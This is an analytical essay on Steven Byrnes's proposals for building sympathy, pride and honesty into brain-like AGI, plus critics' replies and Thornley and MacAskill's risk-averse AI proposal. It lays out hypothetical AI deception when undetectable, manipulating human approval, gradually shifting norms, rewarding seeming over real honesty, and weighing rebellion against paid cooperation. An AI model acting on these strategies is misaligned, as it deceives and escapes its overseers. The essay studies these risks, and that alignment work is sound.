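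Byrnes wants an AGI to learn sympathy from videos, but not to care about the welfare of a photograph. It would have to treat a face on a screen as evidence about a real person, and learn that the image itself feels nothing. He thinks people in cultures full of photographs and mirrors learn this easily. He also speculates that in the Near East, before a gradual change around 1300–800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults, who fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, culture has a good deal of influence on where compassion ends, and human detectors don't determine it.

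### When nobody could catch it

An AI that wanted admiration above all might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Byrnes's pessimist worries that even honesty has a similar problem. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught, which he can do because it might happen. A superintelligence could think of lies so safe that getting caught would be inconceivable to it, so if imagining getting caught is what keeps people honest, nothing would stop the AI from lying.

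The optimist replies that people also act out of pride, including pride in being someone a cartoon character would approve of. This pride gives nobody a reason to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some fans write stories in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

The human evidence partly supports both of them. Most of the students who divided $10 in complete anonymity kept all of it, but some still gave, so for many people much of their generosity does seem to depend on being seen, though not for everyone. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI takes pride in the right things for the right reasons.

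### When outcomes outweigh conduct

If an agent wants something and you forbid one way of getting it, it may find the most similar way you haven't forbidden. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Suppose an AGI wants a universe full of pleasure and also takes pride in following social norms. It could follow every norm while its influence gradually shifted them, until people accepted a drug they would once have refused.

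Byrnes's pessimist thinks an AI's desire for pleasure would win out over its pride, because pride depends on human opinions, which the AI can change. The optimist says that an AI with good values would notice the pattern in its own behaviour and disapprove of it. A single superintelligence could look ahead, unlike human culture, which drifts because nobody is in charge of it.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Pride was supposed to be safe because it isn't about outcomes, but now it has to include concern for the distant future. The optimist answers that people see their lives as stories with a past, present and future. An AI could want to be cooperative now and also want to be a force that leads people to a good future. The pessimist replies that these wishes will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the second will be strong enough. They end by agreeing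 that the plan might work.

I would be less confident than the optimist about the AI noticing the drift.

If the AI models its imagined audience on living people, the audience will change as those people change, and it may find each small step acceptable. To avoid this, the AI would have to keep checking what people at the start would have thought.

This problem also arises without human-like drives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's virtue only has to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, and doesn't need human-like concepts or drives behind it. He admits that this doesn't answer the worry about nearest unblocked strategies.

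### Two routes to pride in a virtue

Since so much depends on what the AI takes pride in, Byrnes asks how people come to be proud of one thing and not another. He describes two routes as the ends of a spectrum and illustrates them with Bob, a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob takes up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs, and their approval makes him proud of his expertise.

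On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. His excitement about it leads him to admire other enthusiasts, and he becomes proud to be like them. Byrnes thinks some cross-talk between thoughts may produce the same result more directly, but he is unsure how it works and considers this an important question to settle.

The wine example can also be applied to honesty. On the person-first route, the designers choose a person for the AI to admire, such as Hugh, who values honesty. But they can't choose what the AI learns from Hugh's approval. Hugh approves of answers that seem honest to him, whether or not they are.

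Suppose the AI follows the simple learning rule with a learning rate of 0.1, Hugh's approval gives a reward of 1, and the AI has two concepts, "I seem honest" and "I am honest". After ten honest answers that Hugh believes, each concept has a weight of about 0.45. If the AI then tells 20 lies that Hugh also believes, the weight of "I seem honest" rises to 0.93. If it also tells him 20 truths that he takes for lies and doesn't reward, the weight of "I am honest" falls to 0.05. Byrnes adds that the concept "I seem honest" is easier to learn in the first place, because it helps the AI predict how Hugh will react.

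This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's example of Alex, who won't deceive Hugh because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the plan. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes presents Alex as proof that a brain can work this way, but doesn't claim that every admirer turns out like him. To become like Alex, an AI has to imagine a Hugh who reacts to the deception itself and not just to what the real Hugh would see.

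Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first route, starting from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Any capable agent will avoid confusion because confusion interferes with its plans, so this dislike doesn't make an AI safe. But if the AI enjoys understanding for its own sake, it may come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. Its honesty would then no longer depend on whether Hugh was pleased. Byrnes explains his own scruples this way, and he admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

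He wants to build an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would read everything people have written, work out how to protect the world from other AIs, and tell people what it thought even when they didn't want to hear it. He prefers this to an AI that wants to be helpful, because people rarely find it helpful to be told repeatedly that they're wrong. The AI would still need some desire for real people's approval, since it has to share its ideas with them and respect their opinions. It would also need to care about the future enough to work on the right things, but not so much that it might escape and act on its own.

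One commenter doubted that truth-seeking people really want truth. Such people could study almost anything, and the commenter suspected that they choose by an unconscious calculation about status. Byrnes replied that the AI would also have long-term goals, which could guide its choice of what to study. He also doubts that evolution could hide such a motive from people. He compares hiding it to editing the code of an untrained image classifier so that, after training, it is confused only about the tyres of Toyota Camrys. No such edit exists, and he thinks genes likewise can't create one particular blind spot in a brain that learns from scratch. That is a good argument against a specialised instinct for self-deception, but people may fail to notice their motives for more ordinary reasons.

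Byrnes finds the scheme convoluted. It relies on an interaction between two reward systems that nobody would have invented without the human example. He describes a pessimist who finds it terrifying to trust such a scheme with unprecedented power, and an optimist who takes its complexity as a sign that researchers are missing a more general theory that would make the scheme look simple and might lead to better ones.

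### Bodies, upbringing and equals

Several critics think the human body and society in which human drives operate matter as much as the drives themselves. A commenter on Byrnes's post about Alex and Hugh pointed out that a person has one brain and one pair of hands, so even someone who cared only about making paperclips would have to persuade others to help. People also grow up among others of similar ability and live with the long-term consequences of how they treat them. An AGI, by contrast, might have thousands of copies of itself and no equals.

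*Alignment is social*, a paper presented at a 2025 machine learning conference, describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If institutions do much to solve this problem, copying what is inside one person's head would leave out part of the solution.

Another commenter suggested that good people may be safe partly because their intelligence is limited. Designers could limit an AI in the same way, but somebody would copy the design and remove the limit. The commenter also asked what would correct an imagined audience if its approval drifted away from what is good. A third critic worried that an AI might seek the approval of its own copies instead of humans.

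Byrnes accepts much of this. He writes that AGIs will differ from people in body, culture and speed, so the same drives may not produce the same behaviour. To the commenter who asked about drift, he replied that he was studying human motives to learn how they work, not necessarily to copy them. The Wright brothers learned a lot from soaring birds, but their plane didn't look like a bird. This is a fair defence of his research, but it leaves open which parts of human life an AI could do without. Only experiments on something like a brain-like AGI could settle that.

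He hopes to make some progress by studying personality. If genes make some adults more truthful or respectful by changing the strength of innate drives, those differences could suggest settings for an AI. One reader who had looked into this warned him that research linking personality to genes and the brain is limited, and that he might have to start almost from scratch.

### What language models may already know

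Language models offer a possible shortcut, since they have learned a lot about people from text. According to *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, people constantly simulate one another to get along, and doing what we expect others to want often feels good in itself, even when they are strangers. An AI also has to get better at simulating people to follow their instructions better. If the hypothesis is right, making AIs more capable may already provide most of what is needed to make them considerate.

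Byrnes's argument that empathy doesn't come automatically with understanding people also applies to AI. Like a skilled con artist, an AI can predict what you want without wanting you to have it. But this doesn't show that today's language models are indifferent. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's 2025 appeal for more research on designing reward functions, argued that training on text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and that reinforcement learning then selects among them. On this view, developers can select kindness from what the model has already learned instead of building it out of innate circuits.

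Byrnes replies that he is worried about a different kind of AI, agents that learn mainly from reward. He expects researchers to return to these agents and thinks they will be much harder to make safe than the language models of 2025. One reason he expects this return is that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters objected that a new driver has already spent years learning to see and move, and drives on roads that people designed for people. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for a change of method than it looks.

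The case for building social rewards thus depends partly on how the most capable AIs will get their goals. If they continue to get them mainly from human text, they may also learn adequate social judgement from it. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate, what to reward becomes an urgent question for language models too, as the same commenter pointed out.

### Paying a cautious AI instead

A rival proposal would make AIs cautious instead of kind. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Their example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

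u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI values $394 at 0.98 and the whole universe at 1. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves the AI with nothing, rebelling is worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it $394 for cooperating, cooperating is worth slightly more than 0.5 (0.51 × 0.98, where 0.98 is rounded down), so the AI cooperates. At the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be offered about 98% of the universe to cooperate.

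With this approach, the AI's other goals matter much less, so designers wouldn't need to label feelings or balance sympathy against pride. Caution about money is also easier to reward accurately than honesty is. But Thornley and MacAskill accept that the deal fails if an AI is almost certain that its rebellion would succeed. They hope to make deals with less powerful AIs first and pay them to help with safety research.

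When a commenter recommended the idea, Byrnes first replied with his objection about advice that merely sounds good. He later asked when such an AI would give honest advice about stopping a dangerous rival AI. If people rejected the advice, the rival would destroy everyone, including the AI, so honest advice helps the AI only if people accept it. If the AI could instead rebel with a 50% chance of success, it would need a better than 50% chance of being believed to choose honesty, and Byrnes doubts that its chance would be that high.

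The commenter proposed letting the AI carry out the plan itself, so that it wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Byrnes answered that the AI would then already be free and could take whatever it wanted without risk. What happened to people would depend on its other goals, which the proposal leaves unspecified. The commenter granted that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but still thought the AI would cooperate if people deferred to it completely.

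Byrnes's objection is strong if, as he assumes, an AI has to save the world from other AIs almost at once. It is weaker against Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, which they present as an extra safeguard for AIs that could still fail. Developers could also combine the two ideas. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that caution about resources is a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world. If so, an AI with human sympathy and pride but without human caution would lack one of the traits that make people safe to live with.
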